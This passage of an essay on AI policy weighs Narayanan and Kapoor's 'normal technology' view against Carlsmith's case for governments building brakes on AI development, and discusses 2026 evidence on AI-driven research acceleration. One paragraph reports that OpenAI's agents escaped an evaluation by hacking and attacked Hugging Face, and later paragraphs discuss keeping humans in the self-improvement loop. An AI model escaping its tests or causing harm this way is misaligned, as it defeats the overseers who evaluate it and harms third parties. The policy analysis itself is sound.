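Emergent abilities are a good reason to test a model before releasing it, because its developer can't reliably predict them. They are a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because officials who can't predict the abilities can't know that they will be intolerable. Thompson's argument about emergent risks therefore supports an ordinary halt that ends with a test. It doesn't require the successor framing, though his worry about self-improvement comes close to it.

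Others deny that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, accepts that AI may spread slowly through the economy but argues that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. It also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for comparing AI with people using AI. AI can never come out ahead in that comparison, because every improvement in AI also helps the people using it.

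Chess is the post's best example. For years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because speed matters unusually much in it. The post's counterexamples are problems where speed was not the obstacle, such as predicting protein shapes and proving theorems. The disagreement matters for human control because a supervisor who can't improve on a machine's decisions may also be unable to spot the bad ones.

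Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions also look doubtful. They wrote that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The post cites research in which AI already forecast better than the median member of the public and was on course to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Its evidence on persuasion is less direct, since winning a debate is different from getting someone to harm themselves. However, it also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

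Yet the post does not call for a pause. It argues that, because AI is abnormal, the United States must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their weapons. It also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience may still hold. Someone can therefore believe that AI is unprecedented without supporting a pause.

A writer in Prospect was sympathetic to the view but disliked the word "normal", because AI can behave in ways that no earlier technology did. The writer gave the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which spent a day in May 2025 bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, so the bizarre behaviour had an ordinary cause and an ordinary fix. Narayanan and Kapoor insist in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*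 that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

### Carlsmith's case for building brakes

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, argues that if developers need more time to make the next generation of AI safe than competition allows, somebody has to be able to slow them down. He thinks many opponents of restraint avoid this point. If they admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, he writes, then "our plan is to die" in those cases.

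He is most confident that governments should gain the ability to stop AI in case stronger evidence of danger appears, which he calls "building the brakes". He doesn't conclude that they should stop it now. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he worries that an international halt could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash that leaves people no safer.

Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress from approving further progress, and thinks approval is harder to organise between countries. An international body judging whether a new model was safe might need to see its algorithms, and governments would then be sharing their most valuable secrets with rivals. A treaty could postpone this problem by halting all progress first. But if some development continued despite the halt, the signatories would soon need a way to approve safe work, and they might not have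 one.

Narayanan and Kapoor can escape his dilemma by denying that such cases are realistic. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. They call this risk "speculative", by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research might settle the matter. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled that out. The chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions people have not yet made.

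The asteroid comparison supports Carlsmith's position more than it supports the normal-technology view. Astronomers prepared for a dangerous asteroid without knowing that one was coming. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test whether it could change the orbit of a dangerous one. This precaution didn't restrict anyone. A register of large chip clusters, or a legal power to suspend training that stayed unused until evaluators found a specified danger, would be closer to NASA's test than to a ban.

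Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice leaves room for giving governments the power to stop a training run. In 2025 they told policymakers to be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expected, and a government without that power is not ready. They could still object that officials tend to use any power they have. The conditions for using it would then matter more than whether AI is a normal technology.

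### The evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that automation's role in AI research would probably grow gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement arrived. They also thought the pace of research had little direct bearing on AI's effects, because those come from deployment. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR's November report on Anthropic attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in progress to AI. Since the pace had doubled, progress was about two-thirds faster than it would have been without AI.

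Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks this understates the change. He reasons that progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance does not supply, so the research itself must have sped up by more. He concludes that recursive self-improvement is under way. Salvaggio is suspicious of the report because Anthropic commissioned it and removed the most useful evidence from the public version. The redactions affect how much of the acceleration an outsider can confidently credit to AI, but not whether progress accelerated.

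These findings weaken the separation between development and deployment. An AI company that uses its model to build the next one is deploying it, and this use spread in a year or two rather than over decades. But software companies can adopt AI without waiting for regulators, patients or new buildings, and medicine has changed more slowly. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is improving AI but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff.

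The attack on Hugging Face is a more direct problem for the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system with bad judgment would fail in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm while the company was only evaluating them, by hacking their way out of the evaluation, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. Early testing therefore protects the public only if the system can't escape the test.

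But the aftermath supported their warning about restrictions. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Controls meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers had left the victim worse equipped. More than 40 companies and other organisations then joined an alliance, launched by Nvidia, to share open security tools.

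Narayanan has since made his position more conditional. In a July 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the framework was correct "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurred. In September he saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion in an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's work AI could do with little human help. He pointed out that companies that let AI write nearly all their code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

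He also regards that human bottleneck as a safeguard. He thinks people need not check every step, but must be involved often enough to understand and direct the process. "Full" recursive self-improvement would remove people from the loop, and Narayanan called this closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds, superintelligence or levels of harm. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to gather evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still maintain that human institutions will limit how fast society changes, and that resilience must become central to managing the risks.

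A limit on the closed loop would be precautionary, since OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet. It would have neither of the other marks, because it would fall on the companies running the loop and a legislature could enact it. It is also close to what Amodei wants from his speed limit. According to *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have instead proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". To enforce that, an official would have to measure intelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can do on a single scale.

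Narayanan's proposal instead requires a way to measure whether humans are involved enough. Like Casar's narrower ban, it could fail if the people approving changes didn't understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that people who must approve every decision a machine makes can end up approving them without scrutiny.
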